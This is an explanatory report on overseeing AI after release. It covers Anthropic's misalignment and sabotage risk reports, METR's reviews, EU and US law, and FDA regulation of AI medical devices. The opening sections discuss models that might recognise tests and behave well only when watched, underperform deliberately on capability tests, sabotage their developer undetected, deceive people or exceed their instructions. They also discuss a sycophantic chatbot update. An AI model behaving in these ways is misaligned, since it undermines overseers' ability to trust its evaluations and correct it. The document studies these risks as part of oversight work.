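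*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the case from eight claims. They fit together roughly as follows:

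1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations may have escaped notice, but should also cause little harm.
5. If known or situational misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would probably reduce the harm.
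6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to reduce the harm even from hidden misalignment of the pervasive kind.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

For the third claim, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. The safeguards include automated monitoring of the models' work inside the company, human or automated review of code changes, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach.

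Several of these claims would be weaker if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility the company lists as a limitation. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, good results reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use. Tests of its abilities could also mislead if it deliberately performed badly.

The assessment also covered Anthropic's most capable model as of 15 July, which only the company's staff used and which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. An examiner who reviewed models only after a company applied to sell them would not yet have seen it.

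### What METR concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was low. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and relied less on its safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

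METR and Anthropic reached the same rating for partly different reasons. The difference matters for the next model because limited capabilities become less reassuring as models improve, while good safeguards or alignment might remain reassuring for longer.

Capabilities are hard to measure. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so the tasks could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research on advanced projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the model's mistakes, past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. The tests measured skill at software and research but did not directly measure whether a model could sabotage its developer without detection.

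For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the report's argument was coherent but, unlike the Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model, they could not check the records behind it.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still cannot assess the examples, but it now knows what the reviewers concluded from them.

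Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after the company's comments without altering any conclusion.

### More access, with limits on publication

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that outsiders need to see material the company cannot publish because it could help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

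The company could still redact confidential information. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

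A review with deeper access produced a more pointed finding about another part of the August risk report, which covered the danger that AI might automate AI research and so speed up the development of more powerful models. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

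Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that it has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. The new terms came a month after the essay, and the loss of the veto meets part of the objection, but METR still cannot stop a release or compel the company to keep giving it access. Its published criticisms are decent evidence that it will disagree with Anthropic in public, but weaker evidence that disagreement will change what Anthropic does.

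METR (2026) considers periodic reviews of a whole company more promising than a single assessment when a model is released. Periodic reviews suit models that staff use for months before any sale, and evidence that accumulates as AI agents work, such as incidents in which an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions or deceived someone. METR has begun to collect and compare such incidents.

### What the law requires after release

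The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It does not require approval before release. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by simulated attack, and assess and reduce those risks. They must secure the models against intruders and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

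In the United States, the main duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models used internally, as Anthropic's unreleased model was. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they do not have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

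These laws would barely have applied to the GPT-4o update. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The European definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious harm to one person's health, but someone would have to connect that harm to the model. California's SB 243 comes closer because it requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. None of these laws requires a company to give notice before it removes a model that people rely on.

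Congress might replace some of the state rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked federal bill that Anthropic drafted. He doubts that it would be clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would override. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to a critic of the bill by pointing to the company's record, including its support for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

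### Licensing on the model of drugs and aircraft

Some researchers would go further and require certification before sale for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed licensing as one option, and *Safe before sale* (2023), from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on American drug regulation. A drug company must show a regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator can demand further studies or withdraw approval later. Aviation authorities likewise approve an aircraft's design, then collect defect reports and can ground the fleet. Under a similar scheme, an AI developer would have to submit evidence at set stages, and a regulator could refuse the model, attach conditions or revoke the licence.

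The main objection to certification before sale is that nobody yet has tests that could support the decision. A drug regulator weighs benefits and harms for patients with a stated disease, and an aircraft has defined limits of speed, weight and altitude. A general-purpose model has no specific intended use or defined operating limits, and METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities even with its hardest tasks. A regulator might therefore approve models on weak evidence, and the licence would give them undeserved authority. Critics also fear that the cost of certification would protect the few companies able to pay it from competition.

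Supporters can reply that missing evidence is a reason to make the developer wait, since the public otherwise bears the risk while researchers work out how to measure it. This argument is serious for models that might cause a catastrophe, but less persuasive for faults like sycophancy. A regulator that examined only new models would have approved GPT-4o in 2024 and never seen the April update. If it had examined every update, it would have had to judge five major ones in a year, and OpenAI might have needed permission to change the system prompt that Sunday night unless there was an exception for emergencies.

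## United States: what device clearance tests and what it requires afterwards

American law already treats medical devices roughly as the licensing proposals would treat frontier models. A manufacturer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI devices, and it has legal duties after the sale. But the FDA permits the sale of nearly all AI devices based on their resemblance to a device already on the market, and no general rule requires manufacturers to measure the software's accuracy once hospitals use it.

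### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines its route to market. Most AI devices are in the middle class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Their manufacturers usually apply for 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer picks a device that is already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it in intended purpose, technology and test performance.

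If a low- or moderate-risk device is new in kind and has no existing device to be compared with, its manufacturer can request De Novo classification and must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Later manufacturers can then use that device as their predicate. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, counted the entries on the FDA's own list of AI devices in September 2026.

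| Route | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices on the FDA's list |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo classification | Safety and effectiveness of a new kind of device | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, but the proportions look stable. A study covered by AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices listed by the end of 2025, also 96.2 per cent, had come through 510(k).

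Comparison with a predicate saves manufacturers from proving again what others have already proved, but small drops in performance can add up. Suppose a program finds 90 of every 100 broken wrists on X-rays, and three later programs find 88, 86 and 84, each cleared by comparison with the one before it. Each drop is small, but the last program misses 16 fractures where the first missed 10. The FDA can ask for more data at any step, so this need not happen. The first device in a chain may also never have had good clinical evidence.

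### The evidence behind a clearance

Many clearances rest on previously collected data, and some on no patient data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a 2026 study, found that a formal clinical trial was reported for 8.6 per cent of devices in that field and a retrospective analysis for 68.6 per cent. No clinical testing was reported for the other 22.8 per cent, which relied on their similarity to a predicate device.

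Hayes (2025) reported in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* that, across all specialties, clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 devices when the FDA cleared them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found that a study design was reported for 368, six of which were tested in randomised trials. The demographic make-up of the people tested was reported for only 31 of the 691 devices, and an assessment of bias for 60. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than they made public, but hospitals can only use the public information when choosing a product.

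Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that AI medical devices improve patients' health. Their review in PLOS Digital Health, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025. They searched the medical literature for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial numbers from the FDA's public summaries and looked for publications from those trials.

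Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials. Twelve of the trials had posted results, and twelve had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Only three had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy. Manufacturers sponsored 32 of the trials, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer, and nine reported subgroup results. Three of those covered race or ethnicity, and none covered language.

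The search probably missed some trials. A manufacturer writes the public summary when it applies for clearance, so the summary can't include a trial that began later. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge they did not look systematically for unregistered studies. They counted only main outcomes, and their own table lists four of their 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. But even if they had found only one in ten of the trials with patient outcomes, only about 2 per cent of devices would have such a trial.

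It is harder to say how much this matters. Software that measures joint angles on X-rays may need only an accuracy test, not a mortality trial. The review did not sort devices by risk or by how independently they act, and it had no comparison group of ordinary devices, which may be just as poorly tested. One of its examples of failure, Epic's sepsis model, doesn't appear to have gone through FDA clearance, so it is a better example of a gap in what the FDA regulates than of weak clearance.

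Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that manufacturers test on varied past data before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and afterwards run a trial at several centres that measures patient outcomes in at least 2,000 people. They say 2,000 is enough to detect differences between subgroups, which is doubtful. A trial would need about 3,200 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10 to 8 per cent, even without dividing them into subgroups (author's own calculation). They also concede that a manufacturer may have replaced the software by the time a trial ends.

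### Software outside device law

The FDA can regulate only software that meets the legal definition of a device. Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded software for hospital administration, healthy living unrelated to disease, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data.

It also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide what to do. To qualify for the exemption, the software must advise a professional and not a patient, let that professional independently review the basis for its advice, and not analyse medical images or signals. Companies that sell image-reading software therefore cannot use the exemption, which may be one reason why radiology accounts for 78 per cent of the devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted.

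The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. In January 2026 the agency revised the guidance, and it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The Congressional Research Service calls the FDA's recent approach "somewhat deregulatory" in certain cases and cites this revision as an example.

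The 2022 version also listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device, four years after Epic released its first sepsis model. A company that judges its product exempt does not have to apply for clearance or report adverse events to the FDA, so a mistaken judgement may go unnoticed for years.

The exemption assumes that a doctor who can check the advice will check it. That is a fair assumption for a tool that suggests a drug and shows the guideline it used. It is weaker for a complicated score that appears during a busy shift, because the doctor may be able to see every input but not have time to work out whether the score makes sense.

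### Reports, recalls and ordered studies

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must send the FDA an adverse event report within 30 calendar days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. The manufacturer has five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they do not have to report malfunctions.

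Suppose software that looks for bleeding on brain scans misses a bleed, and the patient dies. The hospital tells the manufacturer on 10 March, so the report is due by 9 April. If the manufacturer then discovers that the software misses most bleeds on one model of scanner and that the company must warn hospitals urgently, it has five working days from that discovery to report. But if the radiologist also misses the bleed and nobody later connects the death with the software, neither reporting period starts.

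A recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it, so for software it is often an update or a warning to users. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, but they must tell the FDA within ten working days if the recall is meant to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can order a recall when there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death.

The FDA can also require studies after a device goes on sale. It can make them a condition of premarket approval, but only about 1 per cent of AI devices go through premarket approval. For other devices of moderate or high risk, it can order post-market surveillance, mainly when a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The manufacturer of a typical cleared AI device therefore doesn't have to conduct a study unless the FDA orders one.

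Every manufacturer must also run a quality management system, with procedures for collecting feedback, handling complaints and correcting faults. This requirement is the closest thing to a general monitoring duty, and the device industry relies on it heavily when arguing against new rules.

### Updates and change control plans

The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally needs a new application, which suits a hip implant better than software that its developers could improve every few months. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative for AI, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer may include a change control plan in its application, describing the intended changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

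In an invented example, the FDA has cleared the brain-scan software for adults, with a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software on new scans of adults. Each new version must match or beat both figures on a reserved set of 1,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Of these scans, 200 show bleeding. The manufacturer must also tell users what has changed.

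- **Inside the plan:** A retrained version finds 186 of the 200 bleeds and wrongly flags 56 of the other 800 scans. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 93 per cent, so the manufacturer records the test, informs users and releases the update.
- **Outside the plan:** The manufacturer trains the software to find bleeding in children as well. It performs superbly, but the plan covers only adults, so the manufacturer must apply to the FDA again.

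The plan would allow retraining, but a retrained version that found only 180 bleeds would fail the test, so the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

Such a plan lets the FDA influence later versions without examining each one. But a plan with the wrong tests would have the same weakness as OpenAI's checks, which did not stop the sycophantic April update.

### What is binding and what is advice

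FDA guidance sets out the agency's recommendations but does not bind manufacturers. They still have good reason to follow it, because the officials who wrote it also decide on their applications.

| Duty or advice | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Clearance or approval before sale | Binding for software that counts as a device, with some exemptions |
| Adverse event reports | Binding |
| Quality system, including complaint handling | Binding |
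| Recalls | Usually voluntary, but the FDA can order one |
| Studies after sale | Binding if the FDA orders them or makes them a condition of approval |
| Plan to find and fix cybersecurity weaknesses | Binding for devices that can connect to the internet |
| Change control plan | Optional, but a manufacturer that uses one must keep to it |
| Contents of a change control plan for AI | Recommended in final guidance of August 2025 |
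| Plan to monitor an AI device's performance | Recommended in draft guidance of January 2025 |

The January 2025 draft covers the whole life of an AI device, including how a manufacturer should monitor it after release. It was still a draft in October, when Taylor (2026) reported on the FDA's plans in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, but even the final version will be a recommendation.

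Since 2022 the law has required manufacturers of connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing cybersecurity weaknesses after sale. Congress could require a similar plan for drift in an AI device's performance, but has not.

### The argument over monitoring

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It wrote that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks may give a baseline but cannot predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2025) lists the six subjects of the request: performance measures, evaluation methods, data sources, the events that should trigger a closer look, how people interact with the device, and users' experience.

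Manufacturers mostly replied that the FDA already had enough tools. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and the endoscope maker Olympus wanted the agency to rely on quality systems. Olympus pointed out that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and care providers, also favoured the existing framework, but accepted mandatory studies after sale for high-risk devices.

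Their case is strongest for faults that users notice. If software crashes or puts the wrong name on a scan, somebody complains and the manufacturer has to investigate. A slow fall in sensitivity prompts no such complaint. It is found only if somebody follows up patients the software didn't flag, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's first sepsis model. A quality system could require such follow-up, but complaint handling alone would not.

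The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked for monitoring that varies with risk, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. It also asked for better adverse event reports, because the current form's only event categories are malfunction, injury and death. It suggested adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. It argued that vendors should carry the main responsibility for monitoring, since hospitals often cannot see how a product works, and small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor one.

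Hospitals have an obvious interest in giving this work to vendors, but the argument about small hospitals is still a good one. However, a duty on vendors would achieve little unless hospitals shared patients' outcomes with them.

The association also asked the FDA to exempt decision-support and administrative tools from any new monitoring standards. It gave the example of a tool that a hospital needs for only six months. The exemption is reasonable for small, temporary tools, but it could also cover a product that hundreds of hospitals use for years. The racially biased care-programme score might well have counted as an administrative tool.

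The FDA's powers are also disputed. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, a post on a blog for device lawyers, asked what authority the agency would have to add duties for devices it had already cleared, and argued that requirements for AI devices alone would need a change in the law. Congress has since told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. The report was due within 90 days of the agency's 2026 budget becoming law, but it is unclear whether the FDA delivered it.

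### Generative AI devices

Generative AI, which writes text or produces images in response to open-ended requests, is even harder to test before sale. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In March the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to RecovryAI's app for patients. This status offers a manufacturer closer contact with the agency and faster review.

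The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices on 18 August 2026. The agency concedes that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual method of testing a representative sample, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The FDA asks 26 questions in the paper and proposes no policy change, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

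Its main idea is to rate a device's risk on two scales: how independently it acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains what a cholesterol test measures would rate low on both, while software that adjusts insulin doses by itself would rate high on both.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) notes that the agency has been reluctant to do this for other devices. That seems sensible while monitoring is weak. Accepting more uncertainty would bring useful products to patients sooner, but it protects them only if someone measures the right things and the FDA can act on the results before hospitals come to depend on the device.

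The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales but wanted the FDA to refine them, and warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The telemedicine group ATA Action called for manufacturers to be accountable for their devices, wider use of change control plans, and "sandboxes" run jointly by federal and state authorities, where companies could try products under supervision (Pennic, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026).

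Companies disagreed about how urgently they needed rules. Elad Walach, who runs the medical imaging company Aidoc, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many companies were waiting for clarity because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." It is also uncertain how strict any rules will be. The FDA (2026) presented the paper both as a way to protect patients and as part of the Trump administration's effort to get AI products to market faster.

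### Research on monitoring, and the ECRI contract

FDA scientists are working on some of the missing methods for monitoring devices after sale. The agency's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes three projects. One aims to detect inputs unlike the training data, such as a child's scan sent to software trained on adults. Another tracks drift and its effect on performance. The third is federated evaluation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own records and shares only the results. This could help vendors that lack outcome data, although each hospital would still have to establish which patients were really ill.

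In September 2026 the agency also gave Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract to study a "jury" of language models that would evaluate AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations (Pennic (2026), *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). No hospital could pay radiologists to recheck so many. But a jury is better than a single model only if its members make different mistakes. If three models each misjudge 10 per cent of reports, a majority vote is wrong about 3 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 10 per cent when they all misjudge the same reports.

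The most direct attempt to monitor devices in hospitals is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a nonprofit that studies health care safety. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, disclosed the contract at a conference on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) confirmed it on 3 December. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Schabacker was looking for hospitals to help build a way to measure performance over time, and gave no contract value or timetable. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems.

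*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that an advisory group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent evaluations, and that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months start only after recruitment closes, complete results cannot appear before spring 2028. Yesil calls the project a nationwide, real-time system, which goes well beyond what Schabacker described. Hospitals that volunteer may have more staff and better records than most, so their results could be better than other hospitals'.

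Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who may override a device, who may suspend it across a unit, and who may return it to use. The FDA's rules leave most of this to the hospital. Schabacker doubted that human review offers much protection if the reviewer only glances at an X-ray, and wanted hospitals to audit whether reviewers catch serious errors.

### Fairness, consent and usefulness

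American device law is mainly about whether a device is safe and effective for its intended purpose. An ethical reviewer would also ask who benefits from it, whether patients know about it, and whether the hospital should have it.

A device's overall sensitivity can hide worse performance in some groups of patients. A device that finds 92 per cent of cases in most patients, but only 72 per cent in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, has an overall sensitivity of 90 per cent. If its predicate has the same gap, the two devices will look equivalent. FDA reviewers can ask for results by group, but so little demographic data is published that outsiders often cannot check them. After sale, a manufacturer must report an individual death or injury, but has no general duty to report that its device works worse for one group than another.

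Researchers who test an unproven device normally need patients' consent, but once the FDA has cleared the device, device law does not require a hospital to tell patients that software is reading their scans. Emergency callers in Copenhagen would likewise have been no better informed if the software used on their calls had been cleared by the FDA.

The FDA examines a device's usefulness least on the most common route to market, the 510(k). A 510(k) application compares the device with another device, not with care that uses neither. Premarket approval comes closer to testing usefulness because the FDA weighs the device's benefits against its risks, but the agency still does not consider whether the money would do more good spent on another nurse. The hospital has to decide that, and the American Hospital Association's letter suggests that many small hospitals lack the staff to keep checking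 whether they chose well.

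## United States: what adverse event reports and recalls show about AI devices

When a cleared AI device goes wrong in an American hospital, outsiders can learn about it mainly from two public FDA databases. One, called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), contains the adverse event reports the FDA receives, and the other lists recalls. Researchers who have searched both found problems with only a small share of AI devices. This could mean that the devices are safe, or that most of their faults never reach the databases.

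### The 943 reports

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 cleared AI devices to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes grown from patients' samples accounts for 319 of the reports, most of them about misidentified microbes. DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which consumers use with a phone app, accounts for another 275.

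No four AI devices can account for more than 82 per cent of the 943 reports (author's own calculation). Babic and colleagues write that more than 98 per cent came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85 per cent for devices without AI. The first figure is inconsistent with their table, which sorts the reports by type of device and shows that the four types with the most reports account for 776. Even at 82 per cent, the database contains very little about most AI devices.

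Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 AI reports gives the location of the event, though about 90 per cent of reports on all devices lack it too. Location matters more for AI than for most devices because the same software can do well in one hospital and badly in another. The date is missing from 32 per cent of the AI reports, compared with 22 per cent of device reports in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30 per cent, compared with 13 per cent.

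Reporters classed about 91 per cent of the AI events as malfunctions, compared with 77 per cent of events for devices without AI. They classed only two AI events as deaths. In each case, the spouse of a DarioHealth monitor user told the company that the user had died, and the report describes the death as unrelated to the device.

Babic and colleagues also object to an injury report about HeartFlow's heart analysis. A patient received a negative result, later had serious chest pain, and needed an urgent heart procedure after a scan showed that the result was wrong. The company traced the error to an analyst, so Babic and colleagues think the report should not have been classed as an injury. But the reporting rules cover user error as well as faulty software, and the wrong result harmed the patient, so the company was probably right to call it an injury.

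Other searches of MAUDE give different totals. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about 36 of 691 devices. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming. The searches covered different years and devices, and it was also hard to identify AI devices in the database. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, explain that most regulators' databases do not mark which devices contain AI, so researchers match reports to products by name or code. Ong and colleagues also tried to automate the reading of reports, but the results were too inaccurate to use.

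### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports about a device depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × faults per use × share of faults reported

MAUDE contains only the left-hand side. Two invented programs that read brain scans show how misleading it can be.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 40 | 4 |
| Scans read in that year | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
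| Reports per 100,000 scans | 2 | 20 |
| Share of faults that anyone reports | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |
| Actual faults | 80 | 80 |
| Actual faults per 100,000 scans | 4 | 400 |

Program A could have ten times as many reports as program B, while B has ten times as many per scan. If B's users also rarely report faults, its actual fault rate could be a hundred times A's. A company that encourages complaints and files every one may therefore look worse than a careless competitor. Babic and colleagues make the same point about the two products that dominate their data.

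The number of uses is sometimes available elsewhere. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of an implanted gel, used the manufacturer's yearly American sales figures. Sales would be a poor guide to how often AI software is used, since one licence might cover ten scans a day or a thousand. To provide that number, the vendor would have to disclose how many cases its software had processed.

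The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons locate their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. Its manufacturer added AI in 2021. According to Reuters, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. Two patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their strokes. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

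Reports per year rose about ninefold (author's own calculation). Reuters gives no usage figures, so surgeons may have used the system much more often after 2021. They may also have become more willing to report problems. An increase this large deserves an investigation, but the reports cannot show that AI caused it.

The share of faults that people report is even harder to find out. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, list reasons why staff do not report harm from devices in general: they do not connect the harm with the device, do not know how to report it, or work where nobody reports such things. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys in which about 45 per cent of health professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about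 17 per cent had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys.

Manufacturers write nearly all the American adverse event reports. According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, American health facilities submit about 0.5 per cent, and voluntary reporters, such as doctors and patients, submit about 0.7 per cent. Manufacturers usually cannot report a fault until a customer tells them about it.

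A device with few reports can also have a serious fault. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a platform that lets staff monitor patients remotely, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

### Faults that nobody reports

"Malfunction" is harder to define for software that estimates probabilities than for a pump that stops. If a program gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the program may still be working properly, because it also gave a 20 per cent chance of that outcome. But if it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. Babic and colleagues use this example to show that some faults appear only across many patients, while each adverse event report describes a single case.

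An ordinary missed finding may not produce a report either. Suppose software that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays misses a small tumour, and the radiologist, seeing no mark, misses it too. When the cancer causes symptoms a year later, a doctor may find the tumour on the old X-ray. Staff may blame the radiologist, in which case the hospital would not tell the manufacturer. If the manufacturer does hear of the case, it may argue that software with a sensitivity of 90 per cent is expected to miss one tumour in ten. A report is therefore unlikely, and any that is filed will probably come from the manufacturer after a complaint.

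It is even harder to notice when a system works worse for one group. Babic and colleagues imagine skin-cancer software that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so wrongly flags more harmless moles on pale patients. Each of these patients might be grateful for a biopsy that rules out cancer, and the doctor would see a series of sensible precautions. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare false alarms by skin tone. A hospital that did so would have no duty to report the result, and the manufacturer might not have one either, since an unnecessary biopsy might not count as a serious injury.

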